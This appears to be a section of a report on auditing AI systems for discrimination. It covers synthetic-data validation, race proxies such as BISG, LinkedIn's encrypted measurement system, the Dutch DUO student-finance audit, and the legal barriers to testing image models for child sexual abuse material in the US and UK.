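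How much a 25% success rate matters depends on what the attacker already knows. Half of the records in the contest came from the training data, so when the winning team claimed that a record was in that data, it would have been right about 71% of the time (25 out of every 35). If only one record in a hundred had come from the training data, the team would have been right about 2.5% of the time.

These are averages, and the risk is probably higher for people in small groups. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) explains that attacks work best where a generator has copied its training data too closely, which happens disproportionately with under-represented groups. The people whom a bias audit most needs to represent are therefore the hardest to hide. More randomness would protect them, but it would also blur the results for their group more than for a large one.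 (The generator that collapsed was a differentially private one.)

### Combining separate datasets

Sometimes the information an auditor needs is split between two sources. A bank has records of its applicants' occupations, savings and loan decisions, while a census shows how many people of each ethnicity work in each occupation. Neither shows how often the bank approves applicants of each ethnicity.

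Separate totals alone can't answer this. Suppose that a group makes up 20% of applicants and that the bank approves 90% of all applicants. Out of 1,000 applicants, 200 belong to the group, and the bank rejects 100 in total. Anywhere from none to all of those 100 could belong to the group, so the group's approval rate could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

More generally, let *g* be the group's share of applicants, *a* the overall approval rate, *r* the group's approval rate and *s* the rate for everyone else. The overall rate is a weighted average:

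*a* = *g* × *r* + (1 − *g*) × *s*

Solving for the group's rate gives:

*r* = (*a* − (1 − *g*) × *s*) / *g*

The auditor knows *a* and *g* but not *s*. Since *s* can't be more than 1, *r* can't be less than (0.9 − 0.8) / 0.2, or 50%. It can be as high as 100%, in which case *s* is 87.5%. The totals are therefore consistent with a group rate anywhere from half of everyone else's to 14% above it.

Occupation can narrow this range. Suppose the bank rejected 10 of 500 salaried applicants and 90 of 500 self-employed ones, and that, judging by the census, 160 of the group's 200 applicants are salaried and 40 are self-employed. At most, the bank rejected 10 salaried and 40 self-employed applicants from the group, so it approved at least 150 of the 200, or 75%.

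| What the auditor knows or assumes | Group's approval rate |
|---|---|
| The two totals | 50–100% |
| Also the figures by occupation | 75–100% |
| Also that the bank approved at least 70% of the group's self-employed applicants | 89–100% |
| The figures by occupation, and that ethnicity makes no difference within an occupation | 94.8% |

Knowing applicants' occupations doesn't always narrow the range. If 160 of the group's applicants were self-employed and 40 salaried, the group could again have received all 100 rejections or none, so the range would still be 50–100%.

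The last row of the table gives a single answer only under the assumption that the bank treats people in the same occupation alike. An auditor who makes this assumption can find only bias that works through occupation. If self-employed people from the group have less in savings than other self-employed people, and the bank's model rewards savings, the estimate will miss the resulting bias.

#### What happened when researchers tried it

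*Beyond Internal Data: Constructing Complete Datasets for Fairness Testing* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) used assumptions of this kind to build complete synthetic test sets. It split each of three well-known datasets, on income, reoffending and credit, into two tables that shared one column. One table had people's race, sex or age, and the other had most of the facts that a model would use. The researchers then rejoined the tables statistically in three ways. Two methods assumed that the columns found only in one table were unrelated to those found only in the other, once the shared column was known. The third assumed that a hidden category explained how all the columns were related.

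They trained a simple model, tested it on the synthetic data and on real data, and compared the ratio between groups' rates of favourable outcomes in each. For race in the reoffending data, the synthetic ratio was always within 0.06 of the real one. It differed by 0.06 to 0.14 for race in the income data, and by 0.17 to 0.22 for age in the credit data. The age results were not clearly better than those from a crude method that treats every column as unrelated. An error of 0.2 could turn a real ratio of 0.7, which fails the four-fifths rule, into 0.9, which passes.

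The best results also came from the least realistic set-up. The shared column in the reoffending data was a risk score from the criminal justice system, and censuses don't record such scores. Each pair of tables came from a single dataset, so both tables described the same population. In practice, a bank's applicants may differ from other people in the same occupations.

A companion paper, *Beyond Internal Data: Bounding and Estimating Fairness from Incomplete Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), avoids these assumptions by calculating the full range of possible answers, as in the loan example. In 25,000 simulated cases with three yes-or-no variables, the range always contained the true gap between the groups' approval rates, but it was 57 percentage points wide on average.

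The paper suggests using the average of all possible answers as an estimate. Over the 25,000 cases, the errors almost cancelled out, but the estimate for a single case was typically off by about 15 points. The simulated populations were also random, so there is no reason to expect a real lender's bias to lie near the middle of the range.

Even a wide range of possible ratios can be enough to show whether a model passes the four-fifths rule. For the income data, every possible ratio was below 0.8, so an auditor could have told that the model failed without linking the two tables. If the range includes both passing and failing ratios, the auditor needs better data.

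### Checking a substitute before relying on it

A synthetic dataset can look realistic and still give the wrong answer, so testers should check it against real people before they report a result from it. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Write down the result that the synthetic data are supposed to reproduce, such as the gap between two groups' rejection rates, and how large an error would be acceptable.
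2. Get a small sample of real records or answers that played no part in making the synthetic data. Keep it with whoever already holds it, let as few people as possible see it, and take away only totals.
3. Run the same test on both. Compare the result for each group, and for combinations such as older Black women where there are enough people, as well as the averages.
4. Compare the synthetic data with something simpler. If personas predict people's answers no better than a lookup table does, use the table.
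5. Look for false alarms and missed problems. Check some questions on which the real groups agree, and plant a known gap to see whether the test finds it.
6. Repeat the test with another generator, set of names or wording. If the conclusion changes, report that.
7. If the data came from real records, attack them before sharing them. Concentrate on unusual people, because a low average success rate may hide a high one for them.

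A small sample of real data can reveal a gross error in synthetic data, but it can't prove that the synthetic data is accurate. With 100 real people in each group and rejection rates near 50%, the measured gap in rejection rates has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Cutting that to 5 points takes about 770 people per group, and a tester with that many could measure the gap without synthetic data.

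Validating synthetic data is most worthwhile when the tester will use it many times, for example to test every new version of a hiring tool or to let outside auditors run their own tests. A check on applicants in one city doesn't validate the data for another, and the tester should repeat the check when the applicants change.

The report should also name the conclusions that the substitute can't support, even if it passed every check:

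| Substitute | Example of an unsupported claim | What the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| CVs with swapped names | The tool costs this group 400 interviews a year | Real applicants' outcomes by group |
| Personas | Blind users are happy with the chatbot | Answers from blind users |
| Generated faces | The age check is accurate to within two years | Photographs of people of known age |
| Tables modelled on real records | The system works for a group with 12 real patients | More patients from that group |
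| Combined datasets | The bank treats people in the same occupation alike | Ethnicity and outcomes in the same records |

A substitute that fails these checks can still help the tester write the explanation that Article 4a requires, because a documented failure on a small real sample is better evidence than a general argument that synthetic data would not be enough. The small sample needs a legal basis too, so the tester should begin with volunteers or existing totals if either can reveal the same failure.

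## Measuring discrimination without a file of everyone's race

An auditor comparing how a system treats different ethnic groups needs to know roughly who belongs to which, but doesn't have to keep a list of everyone's ethnicity. A lender can estimate its applicants' race from their surnames and addresses, and a statistics office can tell an agency what share of the people it investigated were migrants without naming any of them.

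### Where the labels can come from

Self-report is usually the most accurate source of data on race, but the people who volunteer it are rarely typical. About 35% of the white members who answered LinkedIn's voluntary survey held senior jobs, while LinkedIn estimates the share among white members in general at about 23%. Osoba and colleagues attribute the difference to who answers. An audit based only on the survey would therefore overrepresent people in senior jobs.

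A demographic proxy estimates someone's group from other facts. It covers almost anyone with a name and an address, but it is wrong about many of them. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that a weak proxy can make bias look smaller or larger than it is.

Official statistics can be nearly complete, but they cover only facts that the state records, and testers can use them only if the statistics office agrees to help. The Dutch office records where residents and their parents were born, but not their grandparents, so it counts the grandchild of Moroccan immigrants as Dutch.

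### How BISG estimates race

The best-known proxy for race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. Health researchers developed it to study racial disparities in care, and financial regulators adopted it because most lenders are not allowed to ask applicants about race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) describes the controversy that followed. In 2013 US authorities ordered the car-loan company Ally to pay $80 million to customers, in the first of several cases that relied on proxies. Republican staff of a House committee called the method "junk science". Colorado and New York are now considering similar estimates for testing insurers.

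BISG starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, taken from census tables, and adjusts it for where the person lives:

*P*(*r* | *s*, *g*) = *P*(*r* | *s*) × *P*(*g* | *r*) / Σ [*P*(*r′* | *s*) × *P*(*g* | *r′*)]

Here *r* is the group, *s* the surname and *g* the area. The Σ adds up the same product for every group, so that the probabilities total 1.

Suppose a person has a surname shared by many people, 70% of whom belong to group A and 30% to group B. The person lives in an area where 0.1% of all the As in the country and 0.3% of all the Bs live.

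| Group | From the surname | Share of the group living in the area | Product | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 / 0.0016 ≈ 44% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 / 0.0016 ≈ 56% |

The address has turned a probable A into a slightly more probable B.

The third column needs the share of each group that lives in the area, which is easy to confuse with the share of the area's residents who belong to each group. If the country has 20 million As and 2 million Bs, then 20,000 As and 6,000 Bs live in this area, and 77% of its residents are As. Living there is still evidence of being a B, because a B is three times as likely as an A to live there. The surname figure already reflects how many more As there are nationally, so using the area's make-up would count that difference twice.

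BISG also assumes that within a racial or ethnic group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. This assumption fails whenever relatives with the same surname settle near one another.

The racial categories also limit what an audit can detect. LinkedIn uses tables from the 2010 census, which have six groups and none for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent, so an audit that uses these tables can't detect bias against them. The US government added that category to its standard in 2024, but federal agencies have until March 2029 to adopt it. Osoba and colleagues doubt that BISG would transfer well to Europe, where the groups that matter (migrants, religious minorities, Roma) and the official records differ between countries.

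### How good probabilities can give a bad answer

Suppose a system selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. The auditor has data on 1,000 people and a proxy that estimates each person's probability of being in A. The proxy assigns 0.8 to half the people and 0.2 to the other half. It is perfectly calibrated, so 80% of the first half and 20% of the second are in A. The system's selections depend only on people's true group.

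| Probability of being in A | True As | True Bs | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 400 | 100 | 240 + 40 = 280 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 400 | 60 + 160 = 220 |

The auditor can see the probabilities and who was selected, but not the true groups. A common method is to count each person partly towards each group, so that someone with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of an A and 0.2 of a B:

Rate for A = (0.8 × 280 + 0.2 × 220) / (0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 500) = 268 / 500 = 53.6%

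Rate for B = (0.2 × 280 + 0.8 × 220) / (0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 500) = 232 / 500 = 46.4%

The measured gap is 7.2 points, not 20, because only 68% of the weight in A's average comes from real As. The other 32% comes from Bs, who lower it. The As in B's average raise that average by the same amount.

The general rule comes from two facts. The weighted gap always equals the covariance between probability and selection, divided by *p̄*(1 − *p̄*), where *p̄* is the average probability. And if selection depends only on true group, each person's expected chance of selection rises in a straight line with *p*, with a slope equal to the true gap. The covariance is then the true gap times the variance of *p*, so:

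measured gap = true gap × Var(*p*) / [*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)]

In the example, *p̄* is 0.5 and every probability is 0.3 away from it. The variance is 0.09, and 0.09 / 0.25 is 0.36, so the 20-point gap is measured as 7.2 points. If everyone's probability were 0.5, the measured gap would be zero however badly the system treated group B. More data would make the 7.2-point estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 20.

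Assigning everyone to their more likely group gives selection rates of 56% and 44%, a gap of 12 points. The auditor could also fit a straight line to the selection rates. They rise by 12 points as the probability rises by 0.6, so the line rises by 20 points between probabilities of 0 and 1, which is the correct gap in this example.

But the straight line gives the right answer only because selection depends only on true group. Suppose instead that the two halves are two neighbourhoods, and that the system selects 56% of people in one and 44% in the other, regardless of group. It again selects 280 and 220 people, and the auditor's data look the same, but the true rates are now 53.6% for A and 46.4% for B.

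| What selection depends on | True gap | Weighted estimate | Most likely group | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True group | 20 | 7.2 | 12 | 20 |
| Neighbourhood | 7.2 | 7.2 | 12 | 20 |

The auditor can't tell from the data which row is true. Without any assumptions, the 500 people selected could include anywhere from 180 to 380 As, so the gap could be anything from 28 points in B's favour to 52 points in A's.

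### A test on 1.85 million voters

North Carolina publishes its voters' names and self-reported race, so researchers can check proxies for race against the voters' own answers. Xin and colleagues combined the records of 1.85 million of these voters with local car insurance prices. They estimated each voter's race with a version of BISG that also uses first names, then assigned each voter to the most likely group.

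The proxy matched the self-report for 81% of all voters. According to the paper's counts, it labelled only 65% of Black voters correctly and labelled 32% of them white. The paper reports 74% accuracy for Black voters, but that figure is the share of people labelled Black who had said they were Black.

Xin and colleagues then measured how much more each group paid per month than white voters did. To isolate the effect of assigning voters to the wrong racial group, they also replaced each voter's price with the average for that voter's true race and repeated the comparison with the proxy labels.

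| Group | Gap by self-report | Gap from mixing alone | Gap by proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

Mixing shrank every gap, as in the worked example, yet the full proxy estimate for Black voters was 29% too high. This is probably because the proxy and the prices both depended on where people live, so the estimate partly compared neighbourhoods. A white voter in a mostly Black area, who pays that area's prices, is more likely to be labelled "Black", just as a Black voter in a mostly white area is more likely to be labelled "white".

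Xin and colleagues found support for this explanation. Errors were larger in postcodes whose racial mix differed more from the state's, and the errors this didn't explain were still related to prices. Adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment didn't solve the problem either. It reduced the gap for Black voters to $1.74 by self-report and $2.27 by proxy. The proxy was close to right for Asian and Hispanic voters.

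The study probably shows an extreme case. The prices were averages for an imaginary driver with a clean record and a 2017 Honda Accord, and they varied only by postcode, age and sex. If a system used more information about each person, its results would depend less on where people live, and a proxy might then understate the gap.

### Correcting the error or putting bounds on it

Xin and colleagues describe several ways to handle proxy error. Each needs either an extra assumption or some people whose race the auditor knows.

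A method called BIRDiE corrects the shrinkage by using surnames as clues to race. It assumes that two people of the same race who live in the same place, and are alike in the other facts on record, have the same chance of a good outcome whatever their surnames. This might be reasonable for a benefit that a formula allocates without using names, but it is a poor assumption for a model that screens CVs, because the surname itself may affect the model's output.

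Other researchers have tried to improve the probabilities. One adjustment makes BISG's estimates agree with known population totals, which counters its tendency to miss members of minorities. Others use people whose race is known to train a model on neighbourhood characteristics or on the particular setting of the audit. Better probabilities are closer to 0 or 1, so the measured gap shrinks less. But calibration alone is not enough, since the proxy in the worked example was perfectly calibrated and the measured gap was still almost two-thirds smaller than the true gap.

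The cautious choice is to report a range. Kallus and colleagues showed how to calculate every gap that is consistent with the data, and Elzayn and colleagues used bounds to study racial disparities in US tax audits. The full range is often too wide to be useful, as it was in the example. It narrows a lot if the auditor can defend two further claims. The first is that As do better than Bs who have the same estimated probability of being in A. The second is that, within each true group, people with a higher probability do at least as well as people with a lower one. The true gap then lies between the weighted estimate and the straight-line estimate, so between 7.2 and 20 points. A few hundred volunteers who state their race could help check both claims.

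### LinkedIn's encrypted measurement

LinkedIn built a system called Privacy-Preserving Probabilistic Race/Ethnicity Estimation, or PPRE, which uses BISG without letting anyone see a member's estimated race next to that member's results. Two teams take part. The responsible-AI team prepares the race probabilities, and the product team holds the results of the AI system under test. A measurement goes like this:

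1. The responsible-AI team takes the self-reports, which about 6% of US members have given, and randomly changes about one in 19 of them.
2. It estimates probabilities with BISG and combines them with the altered self-reports. It then lowers any probability above 0.825 by a small random amount, so that self-reports don't stand out as near-certainties.
3. It encrypts the member IDs with one key and the probabilities with another, sends both to the product team and deletes its readable copy.
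4. The product team encrypts those IDs a second time with its own key, shuffles the rows and sends them back. It also sends its own table, with encrypted IDs and encrypted test results.
5. The responsible-AI team adds its key to the IDs in the product team's table. The same member now has the same doubly encrypted ID in both tables, so the team can join them. It then deletes the IDs.
6. It decrypts the probabilities, which no longer have IDs attached, and uses them to calculate group totals from the encrypted results.
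7. The product team decrypts the totals. Both teams destroy their keys, and LinkedIn deletes all the data on individual members.

The matching works because an ID encrypted twice comes out the same whichever encryption is applied first. Neither team ever creates a key that could decrypt the IDs. Without the shuffle, the responsible-AI team could identify members by their position in the table.

#### Falsifying some of the answers

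The first step changes answers at random, using a technique from the 1960s called randomised response. With six categories, LinkedIn keeps a true answer with probability *e*^ε / (*e*^ε + 5) and otherwise replaces it with one of the other five at random. It sets ε to 4.5, which keeps 94.7% of answers.

This is a form of differential privacy, and it guarantees that any recorded answer is at most *e*^ε times as likely under one true answer as under another. With ε at 4.5, that limit is about 90 times, which is weak protection by itself. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the encryption and deletion provide most of the privacy protection, while the false answers mainly stop someone from identifying survey respondents by comparing repeated measurements.

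Even this much noise matters for small groups. If 1% of respondents are Native American, about 0.95% of all records will be Native Americans correctly recorded, and about 1.04% will be other people wrongly recorded as Native American by the process. More than half the records in the category will be false. An analyst who knows the rate of false answers can correct for it on average, but the result will be less precise.

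#### Adding up numbers that nobody can read

The sixth step relies on additive homomorphic encryption, which lets someone add encrypted numbers, or multiply them by a known number, without decrypting them. This is enough for a weighted average. Suppose three members have probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 of being in a group, and results of 1, 0 and 1. Weighting each result by its probability gives a total of 0.8 + 0 + 0.2 = 1. The weights add up to 1.5, so the group's average is 1 / 1.5, or 67%.

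The responsible-AI team calculates both totals in encrypted form. This kind of encryption doesn't allow division, so the team multiplies both totals by the same secret random number, say 37. The product team decrypts the results, 37 and 55.5, and divides them to get 67%, but never learns the original totals. To estimate the margin of error, the teams repeat the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the data.

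These safeguards protect members against a curious employee or a thief who breaks into one team's storage, but they give less protection against LinkedIn itself. Both teams work for the company, which also has its members' surnames and locations. It could run BISG on them at any time, so members have to trust it not to.

### What LinkedIn found

LinkedIn checked its BISG estimates against the survey answers. Adding first names made little difference. Leaving out location slightly improved the overall fit but made the estimates worse for smaller groups, so the company kept surname and location. This check covers only members who answered the survey. LinkedIn also tested the calculation on invented data, and it passed almost perfectly. That test could not reveal any shrinkage, because LinkedIn had made the race probabilities unrelated to the outcomes.

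Osoba and colleagues report two measurements of real systems. In one, they studied a system that ranks members, checking whether the lower-placed of two neighbours in the ranking tended to turn out more relevant. If this happened when the lower person was Black, Hispanic or Native American and the upper one was not, the system would be ranking members of those groups too low. They merged the races into two groups because comparing six would have required enough neighbouring pairs for each of 15 pairings. They found no significant sign of misranking in the top six places.

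The other measurement tested whether a system that recommends items to members gave each of the six racial groups equally good recommendations. The groups' 96% confidence intervals all overlapped, which LinkedIn classes as low bias. Oddly, every group's score was less than 80% of the score for the system's full test data. Osoba and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the measurement leaves out members abroad and in certain US states, so the members it covered were noticeably different from the system's users as a whole.

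A test that finds little bias doesn't show that there is none. Osoba and colleagues warn that measured gaps shrink towards zero when members' names and addresses are weak evidence of their race. The ranking test is especially vulnerable to this because it relies on a guess about the race of both neighbours. With the probabilities in the worked example, someone the test weights as an A is actually an A 68% of the time. If neighbours' groups are independent, only 46% of the weight on "an A above a B" would come from pairs where an A really is above a B.

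The rule about overlapping intervals also makes bias harder to find. Two groups' 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant. If the intervals are equally wide, the difference has to be about 40% larger for them not to overlap than for an ordinary two-group test to find it significant. The intervals also leave out the uncertainty in BISG. LinkedIn's results are decent evidence against a large racial gap among the members it measured, but they provide little evidence about a modest one.

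Building such a system is a big job. Testing the software cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable one-party system, mostly because of bugs that appeared only when the two teams' programs interacted. A company with a few thousand customers would do better to send out a careful survey.

#### Meta and Airbnb

Meta uses BISG in its Variance Reduction System, which is meant to reduce racial differences in who sees certain adverts. Airbnb's Project Lighthouse measures whether hosts accept guests of different races equally often, with a third party estimating the guests' race. Both companies involve outsiders in the calculation, whereas LinkedIn does everything itself. Using outsiders makes it harder for the company to link race to individuals, but it also means more parties have to handle the data safely.

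Meta adds random noise to the final totals, while LinkedIn alters individual self-reports at the beginning. Osoba and colleagues consider LinkedIn's approach the stronger guarantee because it protects people before anyone combines their data. However, noise in every record usually distorts a total more than noise added once. LinkedIn adds no further noise to the final totals, which is why it needs its minimum group sizes. Airbnb uses *k*-anonymity instead of differential privacy. This makes people indistinguishable from others in the data by requiring each person's identifying details to match those of at least *k* − 1 others. A companion rule requires enough variety in the sensitive facts within each matching set.

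### Asking the statistics office: the DUO audit

The Dutch student-finance agency DUO paid a larger grant to students who lived away from their parents, and it used a scoring rule to help find those who falsely claimed to. The rule gave each student between 0 and 180 points. Staff chose students to investigate from the resulting list, and contractors visited those students' homes. In June 2023 journalists reported that the visits fell disproportionately on students with a migration background, and the minister stopped the selection.

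The accountancy firm PwC tried to check this using migration statistics for postcodes. It concluded that DUO had probably checked applicants from neighbourhoods with many migrants more often than their scores justified, but it could not determine how the agency had treated migrants themselves. DUO then asked the national statistics office for help.

#### How the office supplied the data

Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) describes how the statistics office worked out the origins of more than 300,000 students and gave the auditors only totals, for 1,401 groups of students across five years. One total might be the number of students born outside Europe who were aged 19 or 20, at university and living 5 to 10 kilometres from their parents. Other totals covered each stage of the process, from the risk score to the outcome of an appeal. The office rounded the totals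 to the nearest ten and withheld any group of ten people or fewer.

This worked particularly well because the scoring rule was crude. With four types of education, five age bands and nine distance bands, there were only 180 combinations, and everyone with the same combination got the same score, so one table could hold everything the rule took into account. A modern model with hundreds of inputs would give almost everyone a different score, so the agency would have to send those scores to the office and get back average scores or selection rates for each group.

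#### What the totals showed

In 2014, 22% of the 248,650 students with the grant had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent had been born outside Europe. Algorithm Audit compared them with students of Dutch origin:

| Stage | Non-European background compared with Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| The rule rated the student high-risk | 2.0 times as often |
| Staff picked the student for a home visit | 6.2 times as often |
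| The student had a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times as likely |

Staff had made the bias worse. Among students the rule had already rated high-risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to pick one with a non-European background. An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed this. The auditors found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and suggested that the working instructions could be the cause. For example, under those instructions student housing was exempt from visits, and staff had to look at whether students were registered with relatives.

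Auditors can't answer every question with totals. They could not tell whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often, because DUO had mostly looked for misuse among those students and its random samples were too small. They also could not study the grandchildren of migrants. When Holstege and colleagues later used software to find the group of students that the rule treated worst, they had to use the totals to estimate how many of that group had a non-European background. They estimated 41%, compared with 10% of the group it treated best.

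The totals were still much more conclusive than the earlier evidence. In *Studiefinanciering* (2024), a letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministry of Education, the minister wrote that the bias now looked stronger than in PwC's study, but that the two methods were not directly comparable. We would expect this difference if postcodes had diluted the gap, but it doesn't prove that they did.

#### What it cost the state

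The government apologised in March 2024 based on the rougher evidence, before the official figures arrived. In October a court threw out the evidence from a home visit because discrimination had led to the visit. On 11 November the minister decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that the selection process had produced between 2012 and June 2023. The decision affected about 10,000 students and would cost €47 million, plus €14 million for administration. The same day, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, the data protection authority published its finding that DUO had broken the GDPR.

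The legal case depended on more than the gap, because EU law sometimes lets an agency justify a rule that hits one group harder if the rule is a suitable and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim. DUO's visits to random samples of students in 2014 and 2017 showed that age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them. Distance had some predictive value, but only for certain distances and only for students in higher education. An auditor who expects a dispute should therefore collect a random sample of outcomes as well as group totals.

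In April 2026 the minister accepted that the state was liable for the harm (Dutch Ministry of Education, *Studiefinanciering*, 2026). Repayments had begun in September 2025. The state now plans to offer €500 to each of about 12,000 students who had a visit but no penalty, and €2,000 plus interest to each of about 10,000 who were penalised. It expects this to cost a further €80 million, about half of it for administration, and to take until 2030. Some of the money will go to students who did cheat, because the state can no longer use the evidence against them.

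### Which approach suits which auditor

The DUO audit used much simpler technology than LinkedIn's measurements but gave a clearer answer, because the statistics office had real data on nearly everyone. Most auditors don't have such a partner, and some also have fewer legal options. New York City, for instance, bars auditors of hiring systems from guessing anyone's race.

| Auditor | Best starting point | What to watch for |
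|---|---|---|
| Employer that can ask its applicants | Voluntary self-report, stored away from recruiters | Applicants who don't answer |
| US lender that may not ask | BISG, reported as a range | Results that depend on where people live |
| Large US platform with few self-reports | BISG with secure computation | Gaps that shrink towards zero, and the cost of building it |
| Public agency in a country with good population records | Totals from the statistics office | Groups that the office doesn't record or is too cautious to report |
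| Several companies that won't share records with one another | A trusted third party that links the data and releases only totals | Who oversees the third party |
| Journalist or campaign group without access to the records | Surnames or neighbourhood totals | Enough to raise a suspicion, but rarely to measure the gap |
| Auditor with outcomes but no clue to anyone's group | Software that looks for badly treated clusters | Clusters that may have nothing to do with a protected group |

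## Testing image models for child sexual abuse material

A company can test whether its image model will draw a politician in handcuffs by prompting it to. It can't test for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) this way, because the model might produce an illegal image. In the United States and the United Kingdom, making such an image with AI can be a serious crime even if the person making it wants to prevent abuse.

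Meanwhile, offenders ignore the law and use these models. The UK Government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The percentage rise it gives implies that the IWF identified 13 in 2024.

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), received 4,700 reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Zewe's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* gives a figure of more than 1.5 million for 2025. That jump probably overstates the growth in new images. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that most of the AI-related reports in 2025 came from Amazon, which had found known abuse images in data it had gathered for training.

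### US law has no exception for testers

US federal law bans sexually explicit images of real children, computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from them, and pictures altered so that an identifiable child appears in a sexual scene. A separate obscenity law covers drawings and other images of children who don't exist. Neither law has an exception for testing AI. Someone who possesses fewer than three images has a narrow defence if they promptly destroy them or report them to the police, without letting anyone else see them. This defence doesn't cover making an image, and a useful test would need far more than two.

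In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) write that in the US even attempting to generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is unlawful, regardless of intent or success. OpenAI has said that it can't test its models for CSAM as it does for other harms because creating or possessing the material is illegal. Stanford researchers who interviewed people at AI companies and elsewhere in 2024 and 2025 found that fear of prosecution was holding back testing. Prosecutors might well decide not to charge a company that tests carefully, but its lawyers can't guarantee that.

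US courts have had little sympathy for people who say they broke these laws for research. In 2000 a federal appeals court ruled against Larry Matthews, a radio journalist who had sent and received illegal images and said he was working on a story. Arkansas has added an exception for AI testing to its criminal law, but a state can't excuse a federal crime, so a company testing there would still risk federal prosecution.

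The prosecution of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, has raised the question of how far the Constitution limits these laws. He was accused of using an AI model to make obscene images of children who didn't exist, and of sending some to a boy. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed the possession charge, because the Supreme Court held in 1969 that people may keep obscene material in their own homes. The judge let the other charges go ahead, including the one for producing the images, and the government appealed the dismissal. Even if the ruling stands, it offers little protection to a company testing a model, because the company would be making the images itself, outside anyone's home, with a model that might reproduce a real child's face.

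### The argument over a safe harbour

Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford, has argued that Congress should create a safe harbour, a rule that would protect testers from prosecution if they meet certain conditions. The current law deters the companies most anxious to obey it from testing, but it does not stop offenders from running the same tests. As a result, a company may learn that its safeguards have failed only when someone reports the resulting images.

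The main objection is that offenders would exploit the rule. A man caught with thousands of images could say he was testing a model, and prosecutors would have to prove otherwise. The Matthews case shows that people make this kind of claim, and a court can't easily tell whether it is true.

This worry is a good reason to reject a general good-faith defence, but it is a much weaker objection to a rule that names the testers in advance. If only approved organisations qualify, and each must register a test before starting it, someone caught with abuse images at home can't invent a test afterwards to excuse them. Lawmakers could also require testers to work on isolated computers and destroy the images by a fixed date, and ban them from using a real child's photograph or name.

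Even a well-run test could do harm. A model may have been trained on photographs of real victims and could produce something that resembles one of them. Images can leak, and somebody may have to look at them. If testers could answer most of the important questions with lawful substitutes, without making any images, there would be little reason to take these risks, and the case for a safe harbour would be much weaker.

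### The UK's power to authorise testers

The UK has chosen to approve testers in advance. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain crimes. The section came into force on 29 June 2026, but a tester has no defence under it until ministers have made the regulations and then authorised that tester. There is no sign so far that ministers have made any regulations, so a company planning a test should check that both steps have happened before it generates anything.

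The UK Home Office's November 2025 *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains why ministers wanted the power. Companies either were "legally blocked" from testing whether a model could produce child sexual abuse material or faced significant legal risk if they tried. They therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards had failed or whether a fix had worked.

#### What the defence can cover

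An earlier version of the bill covered only tests for child sexual abuse. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*, describes how the government widened it to include advice on grooming children, extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. ("Extreme pornography" is a legal category that includes realistic images of life-threatening sexual violence.)

Section 112 lists the offences for which ministers can provide a defence. For England and Wales these include making or possessing indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating a fake intimate image of an adult or asking someone else to create one. An authorised test could therefore go further than the one Reuters ran on Grok, in which reporters avoided asking for full nudity.

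The same Act also created an offence of making or supplying a tool for generating fake intimate images, but the list leaves it out. Testing somebody else's tool wouldn't break that law, but supplying one to a tester might, depending on the circumstances. Ministers can add offences to the list if Parliament agrees.

The activity must be part of testing a technology, or connected with that testing. The test must be for determining either whether someone made or adapted the technology to create prohibited material, or whether the technology can be used to create it. The first kind of test would suit an investigation of a model found on an offender's computer, and the second would suit a developer checking an ordinary image generator before release.

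#### Who could test, and on what conditions

According to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers could authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to test image models. They could also authorise civil servants. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but they don't vote on each tester.

The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, let ministers suspend or withdraw it, and require testers to pay for supervision. They can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The Home Office wanted this offence because an authorised tester might ignore the safety rules and still have a defence against the more serious charges.

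Lord Hanson, the minister who took the measure through the House of Lords, promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The Act doesn't specify them. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that a group would work on protecting sensitive data, preventing leaks and supporting the researchers' wellbeing. Until the regulations appear, nobody can judge whether the safeguards are too weak or so strict that only the largest companies will apply.

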